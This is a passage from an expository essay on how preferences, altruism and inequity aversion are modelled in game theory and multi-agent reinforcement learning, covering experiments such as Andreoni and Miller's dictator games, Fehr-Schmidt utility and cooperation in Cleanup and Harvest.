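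The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that this gives up too much. He takes a preference to be a ranking of alternatives that already takes into account everything that matters to the agent, including duty and other people's welfare. Such a ranking, together with the agent's beliefs, does explain what the agent does.

The strongest argument for Hausman's side is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose an observer sees Alice set off for the club. She may not mind Bob much, or she may mind him a great deal and believe that he is at the cinema. The observer can't work out her preferences from her choice without knowing what she believes, so a preference can't simply be a choice. The observer could also learn about her preferences in other ways, such as by asking her. Some artificial agents fit Hausman's description literally. When a program computes the expected utility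 of each action and carries out the best one, those utilities exist before the choice and help to produce it.

Neither reading limits what the agent ranks highly. At a 1997 workshop panel, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi described rationality as "just an empty shell", a formal device for picking the best move once the agent's motives are given (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998, *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems*). Utility is not one of those motives. A designer can give an agent benevolence, concern for a group or any other goal without making it less rational, though it may become less efficient or less competitive.

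Castelfranchi thinks the technical meaning is supposed to be empty, and he complains that people don't keep it that way. He says everybody agrees that the theory is neutral about motives, but then they bring in profit and selfishness when they adopt it. He holds economists and game theorists chiefly responsible.

The panel's text suggests that he had a reasonable argument. Its introduction describes rationality, "very crudely", as acting in one's own best interest, then gives the formal version, in which the agent maximizes a utility function that could rank anything. Binmore later argues that a workable society can't rely on people being saints and has to accept that they respond to incentives. But in the technical sense, saints respond to incentives as reliably as anyone else, though their incentives are different. Binmore's conclusion needs a further premise about what most people want,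 which may well be true but doesn't follow from the axioms.

The assumption that agents are selfish does not always do much harm. Cudd mentions Keith Dowding's view that it is roughly correct in models of whole markets and gives good estimates of total demand. It is riskier in a two-player game, where the outcome can depend on what one player wants.

### Putting a price on generosity

Sen complained in 1977 that there had been very few systematic tests of consistency in everyday choice. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran a laboratory test of consistency in choices about giving. They had 176 volunteers from economics courses play a dictator game, in which each volunteer divided tokens with an anonymous partner who had no say.

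The new element was the price of giving. In one decision the subject had 60 tokens, each worth 2 points if kept and 1 point if passed on, so each point for the partner cost the subject 2 points. In another, a token was worth 1 point if kept and 2 if passed on, so each point for the partner cost half a point. Across all decisions the price ranged from a quarter of a point to 4 points. Most subjects made eight decisions, and the 34 people in the last session made eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters paid out one decision at random, so subjects had a reason to take all of them seriously. The first four sessions took less than an hour each and the last about 70 minutes, so subjects' tastes had little time to change.

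GARP stands for the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A person who picks *A* when *B* was available reveals that they consider *A* at least as good as *B*. These comparisons can form chains, from *A* to *B* to *C*. GARP requires that if a chain leads from *A* down to *B*, the person never picks *B* when *A* would have left part of the budget unspent. For budgets like these, a person's choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

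It isn't hard to construct a pair of choices that breaks the rule. Suppose a subject did this with 60 tokens:

| | Tokens kept | Tokens passed | Subject's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving is expensive (kept tokens worth 2, passed tokens 1) | 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Giving is cheap (kept tokens worth 1, passed tokens 2) | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

When tokens were worth more kept than given, the subject chose 20 points for themselves and 50 for the partner. Keeping 30 tokens would have brought 60 and 30, which is better for both people than 50 and 20. The subject therefore ranked 20 and 50 above 50 and 20. When tokens were worth more given than kept, the subject chose 50 and 20. Keeping 30 tokens would have brought 30 and 60, which is better for both than 20 and 50, so the subject ranked the same two outcomes the other way round. No utility function that rises with both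 people's points can produce both choices.

Someone can pass more tokens when giving is expensive than when it is cheap and still be consistent. For example, a person who always wants equal earnings passes 40 tokens when giving is expensive and 20 when it is cheap, because both people then get 40 points each time.

Of the 176 subjects, 158 never broke any of the revealed-preference axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked. For each of the other 18, the researchers calculated how much they would have to shrink the subject's budgets to remove the contradictions. They treated reductions of up to 5% as negligible, and only three people needed more, so they reported that over 98% of subjects chose consistently. Subject 40 needed the largest reduction, 17%, and no well-behaved ranking could have generated that person's choices.

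Such a high pass rate would mean little if random choices would usually pass too, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 subjects who chose at random. Of these, 78% broke the axioms over eight decisions and 95% over eleven. At those rates, about 143 of 176 people choosing at random would have broken the axioms, compared with 18 of the 176 actual subjects.

Far fewer subjects were selfish than were consistent. Forty subjects, or 23%, kept every token in every decision. Another 25 always equalized the payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them. The remaining 100 were in between, though 43 of them were closest to the selfish pattern. On average, subjects passed about 13 of the 60 tokens when giving was expensive and 19 when it was cheap.

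A ranking can also include ill will. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of points and let subjects choose what a point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If the subject had 10 points and the partner had 130, a value of 10 cents would pay them $1 and $13, while a value of 6 cents would pay them 60 cents and $7.80. Eight of the 34 subjects gave up money in this way at least once, mostly when the partner stood to get more than they did. A well-behaved ranking could account for the choices of only four of the eight. The 98% figure excludes these extra decisions.

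Other experiments suggest that people don't always choose consistently. Andreoni and Miller cite a study by Reinhard Sippel in which subjects chose among eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games, and 95% of them violated GARP. Dividing money between two people is simpler, which may be why people do it more consistently. The result for giving has held up. Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, used a graphical version of the game that yielded enough data to study each subject separately. They too found that standard demand theory described the choices very well and that people differed widely in how much they cared about others. Eckel (2021), reviewing the original experiment in *Giving according to GARP*, concludes that it showed people respond to the price of giving much as shoppers respond to the price of goods.

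The experiment measured how people rank amounts of money, and people seem to care about more than the amounts. When the price of giving was 1, Andreoni and Miller's subjects gave away 23% on average. In two earlier dictator games with a stricter "double-blind" guarantee of anonymity, the averages were 9% and 15%. People's generosity can differ between experiments with the same money at stake if the rest of the situation differs. Andreoni and Miller allow for this by letting preferences shift with features of the situation, but they leave it to later work to test whether the shifts are systematic.

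### Sympathy, commitment and two apples

The choices in the experiment also don't show why the 25 people who split the money equally did so. Some may have enjoyed the thought of the other person having the money, while others may have felt that fairness required an even split and regretted giving the money away.

Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare, such as feeling sick at the knowledge that someone is being tortured. A person who feels no worse for knowing this, but thinks it wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, shows commitment. Sen defines a committed act as one that the person expects to bring them less welfare than another available act. He then widens the definition to include an act that happens to be best for the person, provided that they would still have chosen it if it were not.

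Sen argues that acting on sympathy is egoistic in an important sense, because other people's pleasure is a source of one's own. This seems too quick, given Peacock's point about aims and side effects. But Sen is right that economists can easily accommodate sympathy by treating another person's welfare as one more thing that affects the agent's own. Commitment is harder to accommodate because it separates what people choose from what is good for them, and much of economic theory treats the two as the same.

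He illustrates the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B immediately takes the large apple. A is upset and calls this unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the smaller one, of course. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got.

B wins the argument, but A is still angry. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed seeing B with the large one, then he has lost nothing by B's choice. Sen infers from the anger that A would have acted on commitment. The inference isn't conclusive. According to Peacock, Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the story shows commitment at all. One could also describe A as following a norm, perhaps that whoever chooses takes the smaller apple, and he may be angry mainly because B broke it.

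Sen accepts that commitment hardly matters when people buy most ordinary goods, but he thinks it matters a great deal for honesty, voting and work. To show how odd a world without it would be, he imagines a stranger who asks a local the way to the railway station. The local points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and see whether there is anything valuable inside. Commitment can also lead people to make sacrifices for their class or community, and the cause may be a bad one.

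On Hausman's view, most of this fits easily into a utility function. If A would take the small apple because he thinks it right, then he prefers to take it, all things considered. His ranking isn't a ranking of how well off he will be. Sen has no strong opinion on the correct use of "preference", but he objects to using it to mean both what a person chooses and what makes the person better off. Once an author keeps to one meaning, ordinary commitment refutes psychological egoism but does not conflict with consistency. The nurse can have a utility function whether she sent the money out of sympathy or out of duty.

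Some choices are harder to fit into a consistent set of preferences. Cudd discusses Sen's example of people who take turns picking fruit from a basket. A guest who likes mangoes better than apples takes a mango when there are several, but leaves the last one and takes an apple so as not to seem greedy. These choices seem to show that the guest prefers mangoes to apples and also apples to mangoes. A theorist can remove the contradiction by counting "the last mango" as a different outcome from "a mango". The example of the boys and their apples needs the same repair, since A gets the small apple either way but minds how he came to get it. The repair is sensible, but it makes inconsistency harder to find, as does adding regret to the Allais paradox. Andreoni and Miller's test was meaningful because they fixed the description of the outcomes in advance, as points for each of the two people.

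A deeper difficulty is telling whose goals the agent is pursuing. A defence lawyer, for example, may work hard for an acquittal she doesn't want. Cudd, following Philip Pettit, would ask whether the commitment has changed the lawyer's goals or displaced them. If it has changed them, she now has her own goal of doing her job well, and she maximizes as before. If it has displaced them, she is acting on her client's goal instead of her own. Cudd sees a dilemma here for the usual philosophical account of agency. If the motive comes from outside the lawyer, her act doesn't seem to express her own agency, but if it comes from inside, it hasn't displaced her goals.

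Cudd's solution is the "tacit commitment", which regulates what people do without their ever making it conscious or explicit. That seems right for someone who joins the back of a queue without thinking, but it is less convincing for the lawyer, who knows whose goal she is serving. Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes "meta-rankings", or rankings of rankings, so that a person can judge one set of preferences better than another. This structure can represent both the lawyer's own view of the verdict and her client's. But a payoff matrix has only one number per player in each cell, so whoever fills it in still has to decide which ranking the lawyer is acting on.

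## Writing concern for others into the payoffs

In the network game, each user cares only about their own delay. To model a user who also cares how long the other waits, we need to change only the utility function. The delays, the two actions and the rule of maximizing expected utility can stay the same.

### A weight on the other's payoff

The simplest change is to let each user maximize

own material payoff + *w* × the other's material payoff.

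An agent's material payoff is what it receives itself, here the negative of its own delay. A user with *w* = 0 is selfish, one with *w* = 1 minds a millisecond of the other's delay as much as one of their own, and one with a negative *w* is spiteful.

Choosing C instead of D costs a user 1 and gives the other 3, whichever version the other is running. The user's utility therefore changes by 3*w* − 1, which is positive once *w* exceeds 1/3. If both users have a weight of 1/2, the matrix becomes:

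| | User 2: C | User 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1: C** | −1.5, −1.5 | −4, −2 |
| **User 1: D** | −2, −4 | −4.5, −4.5 |

C is now the dominant action. Both users choose it, and each waits 1 ms instead of 3. They don't have to care about each other as much as about themselves, because a user who cooperates shortens the other's wait by three times as much as they lengthen their own.

The threshold is the same whichever action the other agent takes only because of the particular delays. Hashidate (2026) derives the thresholds for any Prisoner's Dilemma in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*. A lone defector gets *c*, mutual cooperators each get *a*, mutual defectors each get *d*, and a lone cooperator gets *b*. C is then better against a cooperator when *w* exceeds (*c* − *a*)/(*a* − *b*), and better against a defector when *w* exceeds (*d* − *b*)/(*c* − *d*). Each numerator is what the agent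 gives up by cooperating, and each denominator is what the other agent gains.

In one of Hashidate's examples, *c* = 2, *a* = 1, *d* = 0 and *b* = −2. The threshold is 1/3 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector, so a player with a weight of 1/2 wants to do whatever the other player does. Suppose players don't know each other's weights but know that weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Everybody cooperates in one equilibrium and everybody defects in another, although people are equally altruistic in both. The second equilibrium looks fragile, because if players expected 10% of others to cooperate, about 14% would, and if they expected 14%, about 20% would.

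Hashidate also cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which *c* was 7, *d* was 2, *b* was 1, and the payoff from mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 6 in steps of 1. The share of people who cooperated rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. The weight needed against a cooperator fell over the same steps from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the theory correctly predicts the direction of the change. But it has trouble explaining the 23% who cooperated when the payoff was 3, because they needed a weight of 2 if they were sure that their partner would cooperate, and only 0.2 if they were sure that their partner would defect. Most of us seem to be more willing to help people who help us, so a fixed weight probably doesn't fully explain cooperation.

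### Disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones who have less. For two players with material payoffs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, player *i*'s utility is

*x*ᵢ − α × max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β × max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

The first penalty applies when *i* is behind and the second when *i* is ahead, so at most one applies at a time. α and β are often nicknamed envy and guilt. With more players, *i* compares itself with each of the others and averages the penalties. Inequality among the others doesn't matter to *i*.

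Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A person who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. At a β of 1, they would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. α has no such upper limit. A person who is behind and has an α of 4 would pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

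In the network game, inequality arises only when one user chooses C and the other D, which puts them 4 ms apart:

| | User 2: C | User 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1: C** | −1, −1 | −4 − 4α, −4β |
| **User 1: D** | −4β, −4 − 4α | −3, −3 |

If User 2 chooses C, User 1 gets −1 from C and −4β from D, so C is a best reply when β is at least 1/4. If User 2 chooses D, User 1 gets −3 from D and at most −4 from C, so C is never a best reply. When both users have a β of at least 1/4, both choosing C is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing D. The dilemma has become a game of trust, which game theorists call a stag hunt or an assurance game.

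How sure a user must be of the other's cooperation before cooperating also depends on α. If *q* is the probability that the other user chooses C, then C is at least as good as D when *q*β − (1 − *q*)α is at least 1/4. A user whose α and β are both 1/2 must be at least 75% sure that the other will choose C, and raising α to 1 increases this to about 83%. A promise to choose C did not help selfish users, but it can help these two, because a user who believes the promise has a reason to cooperate.

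An altruist with a weight of 1/2 keeps choosing C even against a known defector, but an inequity-averse user defects too, so one selfish user is enough to cause mutual defection. Fehr and Schmidt show a similar result for larger groups, where under some conditions a single selfish player leads all the others to contribute nothing to a public good, even if they care a great deal about equity.

Inequity aversion can also explain why people turn down money. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. According to Fehr and Schmidt, most offers in experiments are between 40% and 50%, hardly any are below 20%, and responders often refuse low ones. A responder with a positive *w* would accept any positive offer, because refusing costs both people money. An inequity-averse responder who is offered a share *y* below one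 half gets *y* − α(1 − 2*y*) from accepting and 0 from refusing, and so refuses anything below α/(1 + 2α), which is a third of the money if α is 1. A negative *w* would also explain the refusals, but it would rule out generosity, whereas the same inequity-averse person can be generous when ahead and refuse when behind.

### Concern as an angle

In social psychology, a person's social value orientation is how they weigh their own outcomes against other people's. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists the main types: some people maximize their own outcome, some the difference between their own outcome and others', some the collective total, and some only other people's outcomes.

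A single angle can describe each of these types. If we plot the agent's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, the agent's orientation is the direction in which it would like to move. An agent with angle φ maximizes cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff. It is selfish at 0°, counts both payoffs equally at 45°, counts only the other's at 90°, and is competitive at −45°. Dividing the formula by cos φ gives the weighted sum again, with *w* = tan φ, so the threshold of 1/3 in the network game corresponds to an angle of about 18.4°.

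In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) instead use the angle as a target. They subtract a penalty from the agent's own reward in proportion to the difference between the target angle and the angle that the actual rewards form. This can lead to different behaviour from the weighted sum. Rewards of 1 each and rewards of 100 each both form an angle of 45°, so the penalty gives an agent with a 45° target no reason to prefer the larger total. Such an agent resembles one that is averse to inequality.

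### How much concern a game needs

We can also turn the question round and ask how much concern a given game requires before its players do what is best for the group. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add *k* times the total welfare, meaning the sum of everyone's payoffs, to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest *k* at which some outcome with the highest total welfare is an equilibrium. (They restrict themselves to equilibria in which nobody randomizes.)

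In the network game, total welfare is −2 if both users choose C and −4 if only one does. A user who switches from C to D while the other stays on C gains 1, and total welfare falls by 2. If *k* times total welfare is added to each user's payoff, the gain becomes 1 − 2*k*, so the user no longer gains by switching once *k* reaches 1/2. The selfishness level is therefore 1/2, the original gain of 1 divided by the welfare loss of 2.

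This is the same threshold as *w* = 1/3. Total welfare includes the user's own payoff, so the user maximizes (1 + *k*) × own payoff + *k* × other's payoff. Dividing by 1 + *k* leaves a weight of *k*/(1 + *k*) on the other's payoff, which is 1/3 when *k* is 1/2.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use a related measure. Each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest fraction that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. In the network game it is 3/4, so the same requirement can take four forms:

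| What the user maximizes | C is better than D when |
|---|---|
| Own + *w* × other's | *w* > 1/3 |
| cos φ × own + sin φ × other's | φ > 18.4° (up to 90°) |
| Own + *k* × total welfare | *k* > 1/2 |
| *s* × own + (1 − *s*) × other's | *s* < 3/4 |

The selfishness level is useful for comparing games. It is 0 in the Battle of the Sexes, where both equilibria give the highest total payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with *n* players, in which each cooperator loses 1 and gives every other player 3, Apt and Schäfer's formula gives 1/(3(*n* − 1) − 1). That is 1/2 for two players and 1/29 for eleven, because each act of cooperation helps more people. In a public goods game, people pay into a pot, and an organizer multiplies the money and shares it out equally. If the organizer doubles the pot, the level rises from 1/2 with four players to 4/5 with ten, because each contributor gets back less of their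 own money.

In some games, such as Cournot competition, the level is infinite. Firms there choose how much to produce, and each firm's output lowers the price for all. When their total profit is at its maximum, a firm that produces slightly more raises its own profit and barely reduces the total. The ratio of its gain to the total loss grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, so no finite *k* removes the temptation to produce more.

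A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee a good result, since the definition requires only that at least one equilibrium be optimal. In Hashidate's example with two equilibria, the level is also 1/2, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium until *w* reaches 1.

### Programs that learn with social rewards

Larger games are too complicated to solve by hand, so researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The reward from the game serves as the material payoff. Researchers add a term that depends on other agents' rewards and see what the program learns to do.

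Two games recur in this work, in several versions. In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in an orchard. The apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and agents get no reward for cleaning it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples around them and never grow back in a bare patch, so agents must leave some uneaten. In both games an agent can usually fine another, in which case the first agent loses 1 from its reward and the second loses 50.

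In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to agents in groups of five. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards counted for progressively less. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either of the two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem without fines: when all five agents had it, two of them cleaned the river consistently. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent was enough to protect the apples because it fined those who took too many, although the fines used up a large part of what the group earned.

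The social term may have done more than make these agents "care" about others. Hughes and colleagues suggest that it works partly as an early warning. An agent that overharvests suffers the consequences much later and may never learn that it caused them, whereas guilt, or a fine from an envious neighbour, comes at once. When the researchers delayed the social term, its benefit disappeared.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In some populations every agent had the same target angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same:

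| Population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (prosocial) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The prosocial agents did hardly any better than the selfish ones, which is less surprising given that agents can meet a 45° target by being equally poor. The altruistic agents produced much more but shared it very unequally. They all wanted the others to have the apples, but someone had to eat them, so a few agents specialized in eating while the rest worked for them.

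Two pure altruists would have a similar problem in the Battle of the Sexes. Each would get 2 from the other's favourite film and 1 from their own, so they would disagree as much as before, but each would now prefer the other's favourite. The mixed populations avoided the extreme division of labour, and in Cleanup they also produced the most.

Later researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of concern. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, replace the weighted sum with

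(*a* × own^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalize inequality more. With *a* = 1/2, for example, payoffs of 9 and 1 are worth 5 when ρ is 1, 4 when ρ is 1/2 and 1.8 when ρ is −1, while payoffs of 5 and 5 are always worth 5. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with this utility function earned more in total than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and shared it more equally. They also judged one another by expected future rewards instead of past ones, so the utility function may not explain all of the improvement.

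### Measuring the threshold by training

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level of three games by training agents in them. They began with a single agent and added others until the game was full. Each agent kept all of its own reward during this stage, so the agents learned selfish habits. Then they lowered *s*, the fraction of its own reward that each agent kept, in steps, and trained for 9,000 episodes at each value. They repeated the procedure five times per game and looked for the largest *s* at which the group did about as well as it ever did.

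In their version of Harvest, with seven agents, the total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%, so the self-interest level lies between 29% and 33%. In Cleanup, also with seven agents, it lies between 25% and 29%. These percentages are much lower than the network game's 75%, but here each agent divides what it gives up among six others. In terms of weights, an apple for another agent has to count for between 1/3 and 2/5 of an apple of one's own in Harvest, and for between 2/5 and 1/2 in Cleanup. The weight in the network game is similar, at 1/3.

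After training with shared rewards, one agent in Cleanup spent all its time cleaning. It ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned by eating them.

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it and a green one gives 2, divided among all five agents. Sharing rewards didn't improve the total, which was surprising because the game looks like a dilemma. When an agent eats a mushroom, more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents that Willis and colleagues trained in the full group from the start never learned this and ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. They would have looked selfish to an observer, even though they were acting against their own long-term interest. An estimate of the self-interest level therefore depends on how well the agents learn,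 as well as on the game.

### When agents differ

Most of these experiments use identical agents, for which unequal rewards are a reasonable sign that somebody is taking advantage. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show how this can go wrong. In one of their examples, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but the second has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence:

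| | Second: C | Second: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First: C** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First: D** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The second prisoner is worse off than the first in every cell. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the first prisoner cooperates whatever the second does, if β is above 1/3. The second prisoner always defects, and envy strengthens the incentive because defecting narrows the gap. The first prisoner then gets −3 and the second gets −5, with the prisoner who has a record exploiting the one who doesn't.

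Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's payoffs to run from its own worst to its own best before comparing them. The two prisoners then look the same, and cooperation emerged faster in the team's experiments with unequal agents. But the rescaling is a moral choice as much as a technical one, because it treats the extra five years as irrelevant to fairness, and not everyone would agree with that.

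Another difficulty is that these programs usually read other agents' rewards directly, which people can't do. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this access in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then applied the prediction to what it saw others doing. In every game tested, the best of these agents cooperated more than selfish ones.

They also compared forms of concern in Cleanup, using groups of five agents. The most productive group consisted of purely benevolent agents that could see the true rewards. It collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A group of inequity-averse agents that relied on their own predictions collected about 12% fewer apples, but each member did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The comparison shows that the group with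 the highest total can still leave one member very badly off. It doesn't isolate the effect of the utility functions, because the groups also had different information.

### Is it still the same game?

One could object that all of this rests on a confusion, because the payoffs in a game are supposed to be utilities, which already reflect everything an agent cares about. On this view, if User 1 minds User 2's delay, the original matrix was wrong, and users with a weight of 1/2 are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they cooperate. If −1, −4, 0 and −3 really were their utilities, with all their kindness included, they would defect.

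The objection is correct about what a Prisoner's Dilemma is. McKee and colleagues make the same distinction with two terms from social psychology. The "given matrix" contains the payoffs that the game's rules set, and the "effective matrix" contains the outcomes as the player values them. Players act on the effective matrix, so two players with the same given matrix may be playing different games.

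But modellers have good reasons to write down both material payoffs and utilities. An experimenter can set the delays or dollars in advance, whereas utilities have to be inferred from choices. A theorist who starts with utilities needs a new set of numbers for every game, while one who starts with material payoffs can estimate a person's *w* in one game, use it to predict what that person will do in the next, and test the prediction. Hashidate cites evidence from Hedegaard and colleagues that a person's preferences of this kind are stable across games and over time, although the dictator games with stricter anonymity suggest that they don't carry over perfectly.

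Material payoffs also have a common unit, which different people's utilities lack, so a theorist can add one user's delay to another's. Adding utilities could also be circular, because if each user's utility included *w* times the other's, the first would contain the second, which would contain the first. The resulting sum converges when *w* is below 1 and ranks outcomes the same way as the weighted sum of material payoffs, but it has no finite value when *w* is 1.

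The separation also helps explain why an agent does something. Someone who weeds a shared garden may like gardening or may like the neighbours, and only in the second case would they stop if the neighbours moved away. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each agent its own reward and an altruism level from −1 to 1, to infer the two separately.

Finally, material payoffs measure how a group is doing independently of its members' utility functions. If we judged the altruists in Cleanup by their own utility functions, the cleaners who earned nothing might count as well off, since they want others to have the apples, and we might miss the inequality that counting apples reveals.

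All of these advantages depend on the agent's concern being a function of material payoffs, and some concerns are not. The economist Matthew Rabin modelled people who are kind to those who mean well and hostile to those who mean harm. Such a person might accept $2 out of $10 from someone who had no choice about the offer but refuse it from someone who could have offered $5. The material payoffs are the same in both cases, so no function of them alone can explain the difference. *Why social preferences matter* points out that this kind of reciprocity also differs from returning favours in the hope of receiving more, because people respond this way even when they have nothing to gain. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but they left intentions out because Rabin's model works only for two-person games and they wanted to study markets and groups.

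## What makes an agent cooperative

A network user who puts a weight of 1/2 on the other user's delay chooses C, and most people would call that user cooperative. Researchers also use the word in several other ways. In *Multiagent Framework*, Poole and Mackworth call a situation "fully cooperative" when the agents share one utility function. Experimenters tend to call C cooperative whatever the reason for choosing it. In game theory, a "cooperative game" is one in which groups can make binding agreements, though the players may still bargain hard over how to split the money. Some economists and philosophers focus on people who ask what "we" should do before asking what "I" should do. An agent can be cooperative in one of these senses but not in the others.

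### Agents that share a goal

Multi-agent AI grew out of distributed AI, which mostly studied agents that wanted the same thing. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that virtually all researchers in the field assumed agents had identical or non-conflicting goals, which they named the benevolent agent assumption. Researchers studied how these agents could best help one another with common tasks or avoid interfering with each other when using the same resources. Such agents share their data freely and carry out the tasks that others request.

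Some researchers thought that assuming agents share the same goals left out too many cases. An automated secretary arranging a meeting with another has to defend its owner's wishes. Autonomous vehicles from two allied armies may meet on a battlefield with different goals, and even enemies may both gain by avoiding combat for a while. Robots building a space station together share a goal, but minor conflicts can still arise when fuel runs low or objects drift, and the robots could resolve them by negotiating.

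Rosenschein and Genesereth started from a payoff matrix and added binding promises. Each agent lists the outcomes it would accept. If some outcomes appear on every list, a fair arbiter picks one, and the agents must carry out their parts. Otherwise, each agent makes the move it had planned to make without a deal.

In the network game, each user could list two outcomes that are better than a 3 ms wait: being the only defector, and mutual C. Mutual C is the only outcome on both lists, so each user waits 1 ms. Selfish users can't rely on an ordinary promise to choose C because either can break it, and the arbiter removes the option of breaking it.

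A Hebrew University page on the history of this research contrasts the "benevolent agents" of earlier systems with "self-interested" ones. In the technical sense, the benevolent agents are self-interested too, since each acts on its own ranking of outcomes and the rankings happen to agree. Other researchers call an agent benevolent if it accepts every request for help. This is a different property, because an agent that shares its colleague's goal should refuse a request if it knows of something more useful to do.

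### Teams with different information

Economists had been studying common goals since the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, treated the study of teams as the first step towards a science of organizations because a team is a particularly simple organization. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. A team has no conflicts of interest to resolve, but it still has to decide who should know what and what each member should do with the information they have.

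Suppose two machines belonging to one firm share a radio channel. In each time slot, each machine has a message to send with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and sees only its own message. A message gets through if exactly one machine transmits, and otherwise it is lost. Both machines have the goal of getting as many messages through as possible, no matter which machine sends them.

A controller that could see both machines' messages would succeed whenever there was at least one to send, which is 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time. If each machine transmits whenever it has a message, they collide 64% of the time and succeed 32% of the time. Their best strategy without communicating is for one machine to transmit whenever it has a message while the other stays silent, which succeeds 80% of the time. This is 16 percentage points below the controller's rate because neither machine can see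 whether the other has a message, and making them more cooperative wouldn't change that.

If a team makes a series of decisions over time, AI researchers call its problem a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes the one-off team problem as the static version of this. A Dec-POMDP consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, one of which is the starting state
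- a set of actions for each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions
- a single reward for the whole group, which depends on the states and everyone's actions
- a set of possible observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations
- a horizon, which is the number of steps

Each agent's policy can use only what that agent has observed so far. The task is to find one policy per agent that together maximize the group's expected total reward. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), mention robot football, where each robot needs a strategy that will work even though the robots can communicate very little during play. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, points out that a Dec-POMDP is the same mathematical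 object as a common-payoff game with partial observations, under a different name.

Bernstein and colleagues wanted to know how hard such problems are to solve. They considered whether a computer can determine, for a horizon shorter than the number of states, if any set of policies achieves a given expected reward. The answer depends on how many agents there are and what they can see:

| Who decides | Complexity | What this means |
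|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete | A computer can solve it in polynomial time |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory is enough, but probably not polynomial time |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time algorithm exists |

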